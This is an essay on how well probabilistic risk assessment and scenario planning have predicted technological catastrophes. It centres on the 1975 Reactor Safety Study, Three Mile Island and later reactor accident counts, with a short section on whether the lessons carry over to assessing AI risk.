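# The track record of probabilistic and scenario-based assessment of technological catastrophe

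## Two ways to assess a catastrophe that has not happened

Assessing a technological catastrophe means judging, before it happens, how a technology could do very large harm, how likely that is and how bad it would be. Engineers and governments have made such judgements about nuclear reactors, spacecraft, laboratories that handle dangerous viruses and, more recently, artificial intelligence. In each case, the catastrophe they are assessing has not happened, so they cannot estimate its likelihood by counting past cases, as an insurer can use last year's car crashes to estimate next year's. A regulator must still decide whether to license a reactor that has never melted down, and a health ministry must still decide how many masks to store.

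Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) calculates how often a system will fail, and how badly, from the probabilities of the smaller failures that would cause it to fail. Scenario work describes ways the future might unfold, usually without assigning probabilities, so that people can test their plans against them. Both have been used long enough to compare some of their results with what happened.

### Three questions

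The usual definition of risk in this field comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They defined the risk of a course of action by three questions, which ask what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what damage would follow. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used this "risk triplet" ever since, and Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, still cites it. Written out, the risk R is a list with one line for each scenario:

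R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

where sᵢ describes the scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ the damage it would do.

Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common shorthand "risk is probability times consequence". An accident that kills one person every year and one that kills 10,000 people once in 10,000 years both average one death a year, but few people would regard them as the same danger. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to keep the whole list of scenarios and draw it as a curve showing the chance of at least a given level of damage.

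They also distinguished frequency, which one would count if one could run the plant over and over, from probability, which is a degree of belief, though people often use the two words interchangeably. An analyst who does not know how frequently an accident happens can therefore still state a probability about that frequency, such as 95 per cent confidence that the accident happens less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Whether the analyst gave a range of this kind or a single number matters a good deal when critics later call a risk figure "wrong".

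### A small calculation

The idea behind PRA is older than the tools for it. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) recounts that in 1953 the statistics director at General Electric's Hanford site, which made plutonium for weapons, proposed treating a reactor disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, studying each link separately and then combining the results. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not get realistic figures, because its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure and its statisticians and reactor engineers did not know each other's fields. The nuclear industry adopted better tools in the 1960s, partly from the Minuteman missile programme, and the first full PRA, the Reactor Safety Study, followed in 1975.

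One of those tools is the event tree. According to the NRC's *Event tree* entry, it starts from an initiating event, some challenge to the plant's operation, and branches according to whether each system succeeds or fails, until every path ends in safe recovery or in damage to the reactor core. Take an invented plant that loses its outside electricity supply once in 20 years on average. Two diesel generators stand by, either of which can run the cooling pumps, and each fails once in 100 demands. The tree has four paths, and only the one on which both generators fail ends badly. If the generators fail independently, its frequency is

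0.05 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000005 per year,

or once in 200,000 years.

A fault tree analyzes the same system in the opposite direction, starting from the failure, "no emergency power", and working back to its causes. An AND gate links the failure to the two generators, since both must fail, and an OR gate links each generator to its possible faults, since any one of them is enough to stop it. An engineer who draws the tree carefully may notice the same fault under both generators, such as contaminated fuel from a single delivery or a flood in the basement that houses them. This is called a common-cause failure because one cause disables several safeguards at once, and it makes the multiplication above invalid.

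Shared causes have a large effect even when they account for few of the failures. Suppose they account for one in ten of each generator's failures. Both generators then fail together once in 1,000 demands from the shared cause alone. The remaining failures, 0.009 per demand for each generator, coincide by chance with a probability of 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.00008. The total is 0.00108, compared with 0.0001 in the independent calculation, which puts the accident at once in about 18,500 years. Adding a third generator would make the independent figure a hundred times smaller, but if the shared cause disables all three, the corrected figure would drop only from 0.00108 to 0.00100.

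So the answer depends mostly on the share of failures with a common cause. That share is hard to measure because such failures are rare, as Chatri, Azhar and colleagues (2026) point out in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*. A full reactor PRA repeats this kind of calculation for thousands or even millions of accident sequences and adds up the results to get the core damage frequency. This is the expected number of core-damaging accidents per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year).

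### Scenarios, worst cases and rehearsals

In scenario planning, which the oil company Shell made famous, planners write several different, internally consistent accounts of the future and test plans against them. A planner might ask how a proposed refinery would fare if oil were scarce, if oil were cheap, or if governments taxed carbon heavily. The aim is to find a decision that holds up tolerably in every scenario, or at least to help managers recognise early which one is arriving. Practitioners often deliberately leave out probabilities because they fear readers will plan for the most likely scenario and ignore the others.

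Governments more often use a single scenario for each danger. The UK's National Risk Register, whose online edition from the Cabinet Office covers 89 risks from cyber attacks to animal disease, assigns each a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible form the danger could take once highly unlikely variations are set aside. The register states that this is not a prediction of what is most likely to happen. A method paper among the documents of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) gives comparison as a further reason for using these scenarios. If every department describes a "challenging yet plausible" case, ministers do not end up comparing the best case of one risk with the worst case of another.

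The scenario helps planners decide how much to prepare, such as how many hospital beds or how much vaccine to have ready. It also comes with a rough rating of likelihood and impact. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2025), which uses a similar method, scores each worst case from 1 to 5 for its likelihood within five years and from 1 to 5 for its impact. But the scores apply only to the chosen version of the danger. They don't measure how likely a milder or worse version is, and a planner who prepares for one kind of pandemic may face another.

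A tabletop exercise is a rehearsal in which decision-makers talk their way through a scripted emergency. Cal Hospital Prepare's *What is the difference between a tabletop exercise, a drill*, a guide that follows the US federal exercise programme, lists two purposes for discussion-based exercises: to familiarise people with existing plans, or to help them write new ones. Under the same programme, FEMA, the US emergency-management agency, has evaluators record strengths, areas for improvement and corrective actions in an after-action report. An exercise can therefore succeed even if nothing like its script ever happens, provided that someone carries out the corrections.

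The two methods overlap, since every line of Kaplan and Garrick's list begins with a scenario and an event tree generates many scenarios. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) even defines risk modelling as the combination of scenario building and risk estimation. It argues that a comprehensive picture of the risk requires scenarios, and that real trade-offs require estimates. The methods differ in what analysts claim for their scenarios. Analysts who produce a PRA claim that their list includes every important way the accident could happen, and they give each entry a weight. Four stories about the oil market come with no weights and no claim to be complete, which makes them harder to refute but also harder to use when dividing money between dangers.

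### Five tests of a track record

In hindsight, one can check five things about any such assessment: whether the number of events matched the expected number, whether the stated probabilities were calibrated, whether the scenarios included the sequence of events that occurred, whether the ranking of dangers was right, and whether anyone acted on it.

Counting comes first because a claimed frequency has definite consequences. If accidents occur at a rate of λ per reactor-year and the reactors have run for T reactor-years, the expected number is λT. Assume also that the rate stays constant and that one accident does not affect the chance of another. The number of accidents then follows the Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly R accidents is

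P(R) = (λT)ᴿ e^(−λT) / R!

and the chance of none at all is e^(−λT).

Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a guide from the NRC's research office, put the American record for light-water reactors at one core-damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years. The formula gives the chance of such a record under different true frequencies:

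| True frequency of core damage | Accidents expected in 3,840 reactor-years | Chance of none | Chance of exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 reactor-years | 0.004 | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.19 | 83% | 16% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.96 | 38% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.84 | 2% | 8% |

One accident fits a frequency of 1 in 4,000 best, but only about twice as well as 1 in 20,000, and it fits 1 in 20,000 better than 1 in 1,000. A single accident is therefore weak evidence about a small probability. Siu and colleagues' range for the frequency, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, runs from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,250, a factor of eighty. A record with no accidents is even weaker evidence, since it would have been likely under either of the two lowest frequencies in the table. One accident can still discredit an extreme claim. If the true frequency were one accident in a million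 reactor-years, the chance of seeing one in this record would have been 1 in 250.

Siu and colleagues object to judging PRA by such counts for two reasons. First, pooling reactors treats them as interchangeable, when they differ in design and site and have changed over the decades, often because of earlier accidents or PRAs. This is a good reason to distrust any single figure for reactors in general, but it is a weaker defense of a set of PRAs covering a whole fleet, because one can add up the separate frequencies and compare the sum with the fleet's record. Second, they insist that PRAs "do not make predictions", just as someone who knows that seven is the most likely total of two dice has not predicted that the next throw will be a seven. That is fair for one throw, but over a thousand throws the same knowledge implies a pattern, and a record far outside it would mean that something was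 wrong with the dice or the model.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of 200 events a 10 per cent chance, about 20 should occur. The test needs many forecasts, so it cannot be applied to a single claim about a catastrophe, but it can be applied to estimates behind the claim that concern more frequent events, such as pump failures. Siu and colleagues report that when the NRC compared component failure rates from operating experience with the values in PRAs, the two were generally consistent. Expert guesses in early PRAs about how often initiating events occur turned out to be too high. Such results give some confidence in a model's inputs, but they do not show whether the model includes every way an accident could happen.

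One test of a scenario-based assessment is whether its list of scenarios included the path the accident actually took. The historian Thomas Wellock writes in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* that fault trees gave realistic odds of a meltdown only if imaginative engineers could identify the many important accident sequences, "a tall order for an accident that had never happened before". Critics of the 1975 study went further, arguing in Kaplan and Garrick's paraphrase that any analysis can cover only a finite number of the infinitely many possible scenarios, and they worried about the ones nobody had thought of.

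Kaplan and Garrick gave two replies to the objection that a list of accident scenarios may be incomplete. The first was that the analysis of every alternative to a reactor has the same gap, so the gap alone is not an argument against reactors. This reply holds only if the alternatives are equally unfamiliar, and a technology with a long history has usually already produced more of its surprises. The second, more interesting reply was to add an "other" category to the list and estimate its frequency from the fact that no such accident had yet occurred.

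Under the Poisson formula, the chance of no unlisted accident in T reactor-years falls to 5 per cent when λT reaches 3. Reactors worldwide had run for about 15,000 reactor-years by 2012, so even a perfect record would have been strong evidence only against frequencies above 1 in 5,000 per reactor-year. An estimate of 1 in 100,000 for "other" therefore rests mostly on prior judgement. A subtler problem is that the count for "other" is always zero, because an accident that occurs is moved onto the list. Kaplan and Garrick state this but do not treat it as a problem. How often the list has had to grow might be a better guide. Analysts added detailed fire models to PRAs after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, and added accidents during shutdown after a French study found that these could matter as much as accidents at full power.

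A list of scenarios can easily pass this test if its entries are vague. "Loss of cooling" covers nearly every meltdown, and "a new respiratory virus" covers nearly every modern pandemic. An entry deserves credit only if it was specific enough for someone to identify which safeguard to strengthen.

An assessment can rank dangers correctly even when its absolute numbers are badly wrong, and a decision may need only the ranking. Siu and colleagues note that when the same model estimates risk before and after a change to the plant, the difference between the two estimates is less sensitive to many of the uncertainties than either estimate alone, because much of the error is common to both. If the model overlooks a whole class of accidents, the ranking also becomes less reliable.

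Whether anyone acted on an assessment depends partly on the reader rather than the analyst, but it belongs here because assessments are meant to inform decisions. Acting on an assessment also makes its accuracy harder to judge. When a PRA exposes a weakness and the owner repairs it, the predicted accident does not happen, and to an outsider the warning looks like a false alarm. Telling the two apart requires a record of what the owner changed and when.

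All five tests depend on which assessments one examines, and the best-known ones are a poor sample. If 300 organisations each write four scenarios, and one scenario in a hundred closely resembles later events by luck alone, about twelve of the 1,200 scenarios will match. The organisations that wrote them can truthfully say they described events in advance, business schools will teach their stories, and hardly anyone will look up the other 1,188. Selection also distorts the record of failures. After a disaster, investigators search the archives for a warning that managers ignored, and they often find one, but nobody searches the archives of plants that ran safely to see how many similar warnings came to nothing.

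Choosing the sample before looking at the outcomes guards against selection bias. The sample might be every probabilistic risk assessment in a national programme or every question in a forecasting tournament, with misses counted as well as hits. Much scenario work has no complete list of this kind, so a famous success shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

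## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, paid for the first full PRA largely because an earlier study had estimated a frightening death toll without calculating its probability. In that study, a 1957 report known as WASH-740, Brookhaven National Laboratory examined what would happen if a reactor suddenly lost its cooling water and both the emergency cooling and the containment building then failed. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) gives the report's estimate as 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. Congress was drafting a law on who would pay for such an accident and wanted an upper limit. Nobody had a method for calculating how likely the accident was, so the AEC polled experts. It reported a probability of around one in a million per reactor-year and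 admitted that no one would ever know the exact figure. According to Bartel, some experts refused to give a number because doing so would suggest that the probability could be calculated.

In 1950 the AEC's safety advisers had already said that a demonstrated probability of one in a million would dispel their worries about the plutonium reactors at Hanford. Nobody had calculated that figure; it was the level at which the advisers would have felt comfortable.

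In 1964 Congress asked for an update. Because reactors had become larger, Brookhaven's worst case rose to perhaps 45,000 deaths, and the AEC again looked for a probability to put the figure in context. Wellock, the NRC's historian, describes two estimates. Planning Research Corporation used very limited operating data to conclude that a major accident was no more likely than one in 500 reactor-years, which would still allow up to two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. The other estimate, based on judgement, some failure data and system diagrams, was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per reactor-year. Even the top of that range is 200,000 times lower than one in 500. Bartel attributes the lower estimate to Planning Research Corporation, whereas Wellock attributes only the one-in-500 figure to it. The AEC's staff judged the estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

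A similar dispute arose a few years later over the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when it needed to. General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion. The AEC's staff thought the shutdown system failed about once in 1,000 demands, and one of the AEC's advisers called General Electric's figure "nonsense". A figure that low is hard to reach without multiplying the probabilities of failures as if they were independent, but a single manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

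By 1972 a senator was demanding the unpublished update, and the AEC's general manager hoped that a new study would "bury" WASH-740. The AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct the study, and Saul Levine of the AEC's staff ran it from day to day. One commissioner, James Ramey, said, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." Ramey relented in May 1973, after Rasmussen roughly estimated the chance of a core melt with serious health effects at one in a million. The estimate gave the AEC, which already had a motive to want a reassuring answer, a reason to expect one. Rasmussen had done little fault-tree work by then, and Wellock calls the estimate more judgement than method.

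### How the study worked

About 60 people worked on the study over three years, at a cost of about $4 million. They analysed two plants. Surry Unit 1 in Virginia has a pressurised-water reactor, in which water under high pressure carries heat from the core to a separate loop that makes steam. Peach Bottom Unit 2 in Pennsylvania has a boiling-water reactor, in which the cooling water itself turns to steam. The team chose them because they were the largest plants of each type about to start up.

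The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, used event trees to lay out possible accidents and fault trees to calculate their probabilities. The team had planned to rely on fault trees, but found that they worked well for calculating how often one system would fail and badly for describing accidents in which several safety systems depend on one another. If a cooling pipe breaks, for example, the event tree divides according to whether the emergency pumps deliver water. If they do not, the core melts, and later branches cover whether sprays and filters catch the escaping radioactivity and how the containment building fails. A separate fault tree gives the chance of failure at each branch.

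Linking the trees let the team account for some of the dependence between failures that had invalidated earlier estimates. Engineers drew each fault tree for the plant's condition at that point in the accident, including everything that had already failed. If the loss of one system would make another useless, they set the second system's failure probability to one instead of multiplying by another small probability. This often raised the probability of the whole sequence considerably.

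Commercial reactors had operated for only about 200 reactor-years, too short a record to show how often a particular kind of valve sticks, so the team took most of its failure rates from fossil-fuelled power stations and chemical plants. It raised the rates for parts that would have to work in radiation or hot steam. It entered each rate as a range, usually spanning a factor of 10 or 100. A computer then drew values from these ranges repeatedly to show how uncertain the result for a whole system was.

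The fault trees also covered human error. Analysts estimated how often operators and maintenance crews would make mistakes. They also looked for places where one person could repeat the same mistake on several supposedly independent components, or where crews were scheduled to test all of those components at once. In many cases, human error and maintenance contributed more to a system's failure than broken hardware did.

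Finally, the team estimated deaths, illness and property damage for 140,000 combinations of possible radioactive releases, weather records and census data.

### A higher probability and a different ranking

The final report of October 1975 put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. Wellock gives one in 17,000 for the draft of August 1974. Both are at least 50 times the one-in-a-million chance that the commissioners had expected Rasmussen to confirm.

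The gap is slightly smaller than it looks, because people had often used "one in a million" for an accident that did serious harm outside the plant, and the team found that most core melts would not. It expected the most likely kind of melt to kill nobody, and it estimated the chance of an accident with ten or more early deaths at one in 3 million per reactor-year. The AEC learned that meltdowns were much more likely than it had supposed, but usually much less deadly.

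More surprisingly, Rasmussen and Levine found that small leaks, human error and common-cause failures contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, the accident regulators had designed their rules around. Small leaks put different demands on the plant than large breaks do. After a large break, the pressure collapses and automatic pumps can flood the core with large volumes of low-pressure water. After a small leak, the pressure stays high, so those pumps don't help, and the plant depends on smaller high-pressure pumps and on operators who understand what is happening.

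Most readers saw none of this, because they read only the executive summary. It compared the risk from 100 reactors with the risks from aeroplane crashes, dam failures and hurricanes. It estimated that a reactor accident killing 1,000 people was as likely as a meteorite strike killing the same number, with each expected once in a million years. Ramey had pushed for such comparisons. They placed observed death rates beside probabilities the team had calculated, with only a note under each chart giving the uncertainty as a factor of five either way. At about this time, NASA was moving away from fault trees because its own results were so uncertain, and opponents of nuclear power used this in their arguments.

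### Browns Ferry and the Lewis review

A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama on 22 March 1975 provided the first test of the draft study, before the final version came out. The fire burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 electrical cables, 628 of them important to safety. Cables for duplicate safety systems ran too close together, against the rules, so a single fire disabled equipment that was supposed to fail independently. After five and a half hours the operators had lost control of all eleven relief valves and could no longer keep the pressure low. The only water still reaching the reactor came from a pump intended for another purpose and too small for the job, but the operators repaired the valves in time.

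The team added an analysis of the fire to its final report and estimated a one in 300 chance that the fire would have melted the core. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) criticised that calculation in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The last four valves had failed after five and a half hours. The team used this single observation as the average time to failure in a random process, which implies a 63 per cent chance (1 − e⁻¹) that the valves would have failed sooner, when the reactor needed more water. In fact, the valves ran on compressed air from a shared tank and failed when the tank ran out. Lewis and colleagues remarked that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has a 15 per cent chance of going 500 miles on the next.

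In 1977, after a congressman complained about the executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study, the NRC appointed seven experts to review the study, including both critics and defenders of it. They concluded that the method was sound and that the NRC should use it more. They could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that it had "greatly understated" the uncertainty. Harold Lewis, the physicist who chaired the group, agreed in an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the study's findings might be right, but said that nobody could measure whether they were.

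The example Lewis and colleagues disliked most was the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of a common-cause failure, the probability that three neighbouring control rods would all fail to enter the core and stop the nuclear reaction. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the three failed independently, the probability was 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred affected all three rods, it was 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁶. The study multiplied these two bounds, took the square root and reported 10⁻⁹. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the degree of arbitrariness "boggles the mind". An ordinary average of the same bounds gives about 5 × 10⁻⁷, some 500 times higher, and the study had no evidence for preferring one average over the other.

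The study's error was much smaller for the shutdown system as a whole. Lewis and colleagues cited one known failure, the West German relays, in 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience. Adjusted for how often a reactor needs an emergency shutdown, that record implied a failure probability four to five times higher than the study's. One event is weak evidence, but an error of that size is far smaller than the gap of many orders of magnitude between General Electric's and the AEC's estimates.

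They also objected that the team had studied two reactors and applied the results to 98 others without widening the uncertainty. Many boiling-water reactors, for instance, lacked the automatic pump trip that cut Peach Bottom's calculated chance of a melt after a failed shutdown by a factor of ten. They criticised the NRC for neglecting the study's sound findings on small leaks, human error and transients (disturbances that force a reactor to shut down), which by September 1978 had hardly affected the agency's research or rules.

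The NRC responded on 18 January 1979, when its chairman sent Congress a policy statement (Hendrie, 1979). In it, the commissioners withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and called the numerical estimate of overall risk unreliable. They also supported wider use of PRA, and the agency's instructions let staff keep using the study to compare designs and rank accident sequences. Newspapers reported the withdrawal. Ten weeks after the statement, a reactor core at Three Mile Island partially melted.

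### The accident

On 28 March 1979, pumps that helped cool Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped. A maintenance error kept the backup pumps from delivering water. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened as designed but then failed to close, although the control panel indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve while the operators, misled by their instruments, shut off pumps that the core needed, and part of the fuel melted. The containment building held nearly all the radioactivity, and people outside the plant received no significant dose.

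The accident was a small leak, made worse by maintenance and operator error, but Bartel is cautious about how much credit to give the study for anticipating it. The Reactor Safety Study's analysis of Surry identified small leaks as a way to damage the core, but it included no sequence in which operators misread an instrument and turned off the pumps they needed. Surry's reactor was made by Westinghouse and Three Mile Island's by Babcock & Wilcox, whose steam generators differ enough that the sequences do not match step for step. The accident fits the study's expectation that a typical melt would do little harm outside the plant, although one accident is weak evidence of what is typical.

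The Reactor Safety Study's finding about small leaks made worse by human error was just specific enough to deserve credit, since it pointed to the high-pressure pumps, the instruments and the training of operators. The match with the accident is also unlikely to be only hindsight, because Lewis and colleagues had picked out small leaks, transients and human error as the study's neglected findings six months earlier. Without that, the match would be weaker evidence, since a 21-volume report mentions so many possible accidents that a reader can find a match for almost anything.

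The study was weaker on fire. Lewis and colleagues said that it had not predicted the Browns Ferry fire, and they doubted its conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. Robert Budnitz, a member of the review group who later ran the NRC's research office, said in a 2015 lecture that the study had missed no important accident sequence. That seems too generous, given the fire and the fact that the team considered only reactors running at full power.

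### One accident in 500 reactor-years

American power reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years by the time of the accident. At one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number was 500 ÷ 20,000, or 0.025, and the chance of at least one was

1 − e^(−0.025) ≈ 2.5 per cent.

The probability was 2.9 per cent using the draft's figure of one in 17,000, and 12 per cent using one in 4,000, the top of the study's uncertainty range.

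The figure of 2.5 per cent is the probability of the accident if the study was right, not the probability that the study was right. It means little until it is compared with the accident's probability under other estimates. Exactly one melt in 500 reactor-years has a probability of 2.4 per cent if the frequency is one in 20,000 and 19 per cent if it is one in 2,000. Someone who could not decide between those frequencies in 1975 should therefore have shifted their odds towards the higher one by a factor of eight after the accident. The old figure of one in a million gives the accident a probability of 0.05 per cent, about fifty times less than the study's estimate does.

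The calculation is also unfair to the study because it ends the count at the accident, which makes any rare event look frequent. The longer American record has one accident in about 3,840 reactor-years. The same two frequencies give that record probabilities of 16 and 28 per cent, so the ratio between them falls from eight to less than two. Some of that fall is due to the accident itself, since operators and regulators changed a good deal afterwards, and the later reactor-years are not a clean continuation of the earlier ones. The worldwide count is a separate matter because it includes different designs and later accidents.

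The damaged reactor was of a design the Reactor Safety Study had not covered, so the accident hardly tests the study's calculation for Surry. But the difference in design does not defend the executive summary, in which the NRC had applied the result to 100 reactors. The Reactor Safety Study had even argued that doing so would overstate the risk, because newer plants had to meet stricter requirements. It had considered how plants tended to improve over time but said little about how much they differed from one another.

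Another defense of the estimate, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, examined the Lewis review alongside reviews published by EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute. It concluded that the study's figures could be too low by a factor of four at most and were most likely too high by a factor of 12. It also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13, so defenders and critics agreed that the study had understated its uncertainty.

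Kaplan and Garrick answered the charge of incompleteness in 1981 by adding an "other" category for unlisted accidents. This would have given little comfort in 1979. Even 500 reactor-years without an unlisted accident would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only frequencies above about one in 170 reactor-years. The record met that condition only if Three Mile Island counted as a listed accident, and people disagreed about whether it did.

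In 1990 the NRC published NUREG-1150, a recalculation for five plants that included Surry and Peach Bottom. The NRC had presented the draft as an update and improvement of the 1975 study, and it drew on 15 more years of research and operating experience. Bartel reports that the results were similar but showed the plants to be somewhat safer. The similarity is evidence that Rasmussen's team made no gross error with the accidents it had listed. It is weaker evidence about the true frequency, because both studies rely on the same kind of model and could miss the same things. The lower figure in 1990 also does not prove that the 1975 figure was too high, because plant owners had made changes in between. By 1978 they had dealt with the largest contributor to the risk of a melt in the pressurised-water reactor, a faulty arrangement of check valves that the 1975 study had uncovered.

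That repair shows that some people did act on the study before the accident. The NRC largely did not act on its findings about small leaks and operator error. The dispute over the total may have made it easier to ignore the ranking, which needed much less precision. Nobody can show that a quicker response would have saved the reactor at Three Mile Island. After the accident, the NRC took up the study's insights slowly. The team had also identified the loss of all electrical power as an important danger, and the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988.

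### Whether the case bears on AI

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of AI, wanted to know whether anyone had ever usefully prepared for an event decades away. An early draft he had written with a colleague cited Rasmussen as someone who had correctly predicted details of Three Mile Island that other experts had missed. He asked Jonah Sinick to check, and the emails appear in Muehlhauser and Sinick (2013), *Can we know what to do about AI?*

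Sinick was unimpressed by the study's prediction of one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, since one had happened in 500. He allowed that it could have been a fluke, but added that Chernobyl, a few years later, would strongly suggest otherwise if the cause was the same. Commenters on his review, published online as *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, pointed out that the causes differed, because Chernobyl's Soviet reactor had no containment building and its operators were running an experiment. Another commenter thought the worldwide total in 1979 was closer to 1,000 or 1,500 reactor-years, which would raise the chance of a meltdown at the study's rate to between 5 and 7 per cent, though many of those reactors were of types that Rasmussen had not studied.

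One of Sinick's three reasons for finding the case of little relevance to AI was that many people already worried about reactors. This may have distinguished reactors from AI in 2013, but it no longer does, and it was always a weak reason to ignore how the study went wrong. Public worry helps explain what went wrong, because it gave the AEC its motive for wanting a reassuring summary.

Another argument was that the issue was specific to nuclear power. This is the strongest of the three arguments, and it is right about the numbers. Rasmussen could borrow failure rates for pumps and valves from chemical plants, and he knew that a large release of radioactivity required the fuel to melt, which greatly narrowed the search for accidents. An analyst of AI catastrophe has no comparable failure rates and no single physical event that every path to catastrophe must include. The study's mistakes, however,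 had little to do with nuclear technology. An analyst in any field could take the geometric mean of two guesses, extend results from two cases to a hundred, or publish a summary more confident than the analysis.

Sinick also objected that the study made a huge number of small predictions instead of a few salient ones. The 21 volumes do contain a huge number of small predictions, but the study also made a prominent numerical claim and a clear claim about which causes mattered most, and people could check both. The small predictions are also useful because operating experience can test them much sooner.

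A better reason to set the case aside for Muehlhauser's question, which Sinick did not give, is that Rasmussen's team was not looking decades ahead. It analysed existing reactors and warned readers not to extend its results beyond 100 reactors or about five years.

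## Reactor accidents since 1979, and the tsunami warnings at Fukushima

By the end of 2024, 653 reactors worldwide had operated for a total of about 20,200 reactor-years (International Atomic Energy Agency [IAEA], 2025). That is forty times the American total at the time of the Three Mile Island accident, and enough to test regulators' targets for core damage frequency. Regulators commonly want a calculated frequency of no more than one in 10,000 reactor-years (10⁻⁴) for older plants and one in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) for new ones.

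### Counting the accidents

Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, compared an accident frequency of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year with the record over 15,000 reactor-years. At that frequency, the expected number of accidents is 0.15 and the chance of none is 86 per cent. Five reactors had suffered core damage: Three Mile Island Unit 2 in 1979, Chernobyl Unit 4 in 1986, and Fukushima Daiichi Units 1, 2 and 3 in 2011. That is a rate of 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, or one in 3,000 reactor-years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³.

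The count of five is strict, based on a common definition under which at least 1 per cent of the core must melt. Other counts are higher. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) adds two accidents at Saint-Laurent in France, in one of which 50 kilograms of fuel melted, and a partial meltdown at Greifswald in East Germany, bringing the total to eight. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) counts ten, even though it counts Fukushima once, because it includes Chapelcross in Scotland and three early American reactors, some of them experimental. Its reactor-years come from a database of power reactors, so an experimental reactor can add an accident to the count without adding its operating time.

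| Accidents counted | Number | Reactor-years | One accident in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima (once) | 3 | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| The same, with Fukushima as three reactors | 5 | 15,000 | 3,000 |
| The five, plus Saint-Laurent (twice) and Greifswald | 8 | 15,247 | 1,900 |
| Fukushima once, plus Chapelcross and early American reactors | 10 | 14,500 | 1,450 |
| Five reactors, updated to the end of 2024 | 5 | 20,200 | 4,000 |
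| Three events, updated to the end of 2024 | 3 | 20,200 | 6,700 |

The answers differ by a factor of less than five, and even the lowest is 15 times higher than 10⁻⁵.

Fukushima counts as three accidents in estimates of the average frequency per reactor because, as Raju points out, each of the three reactors also contributes its operating years to the total. It should count as one when judging how surprising the record is, because the Poisson formula assumes that one accident does not affect the chance of another, and a single wave disabled all three reactors. With Fukushima as one event, the chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years is about one in 2,000 if the frequency is 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year and 19 per cent if it is 10⁻⁴. The world's reactors have almost certainly not been as safe as 10⁻⁵ on average, but 10⁻⁴ fits the record reasonably well.

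The gap is wider for accidents that release a lot of radioactivity. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2018), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, note that PRAs typically put the frequency of these accidents at a tenth of the core damage frequency. Even for plants with a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, that implies at most 0.15 large releases in 15,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of two or more was about 1 per cent, but two occurred, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Sornette and his co-authors call such discrepancies worrisome, but warn against drawing broad conclusions from so few accidents.

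Chernobyl is the most disputable entry, since a PRA for a Western light-water reactor does not cover a Soviet design. For consistency, excluding it would also mean excluding Eastern Europe's 2,300 reactor-years of experience. That would leave two events in about 12,600 reactor-years, or one per 6,300, so the average hardly changes.

Even a correct average accident rate is easy to misuse. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque recount that in June 2011 an engineer and an economist told readers of a French newspaper that a nuclear accident in Europe within 30 years was a certainty. They had divided four exploded reactors by 14,000 reactor-years, multiplied by 143 European reactors and 30 years, and obtained 1.22. That is the expected number of accidents. The probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−1.22), or 70 per cent, assuming reactors stay as dangerous as their past average.

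No core-damage accident occurred in the roughly 4,950 reactor-years from 2013 to 2024. At Raju's average of one accident per 1,900 reactor-years, the expected number was 2.6 and the chance of none was only 7 per cent. At one per 5,000, the chance of none was 37 per cent. The higher averages, at least, therefore seem to overstate the recent risk.

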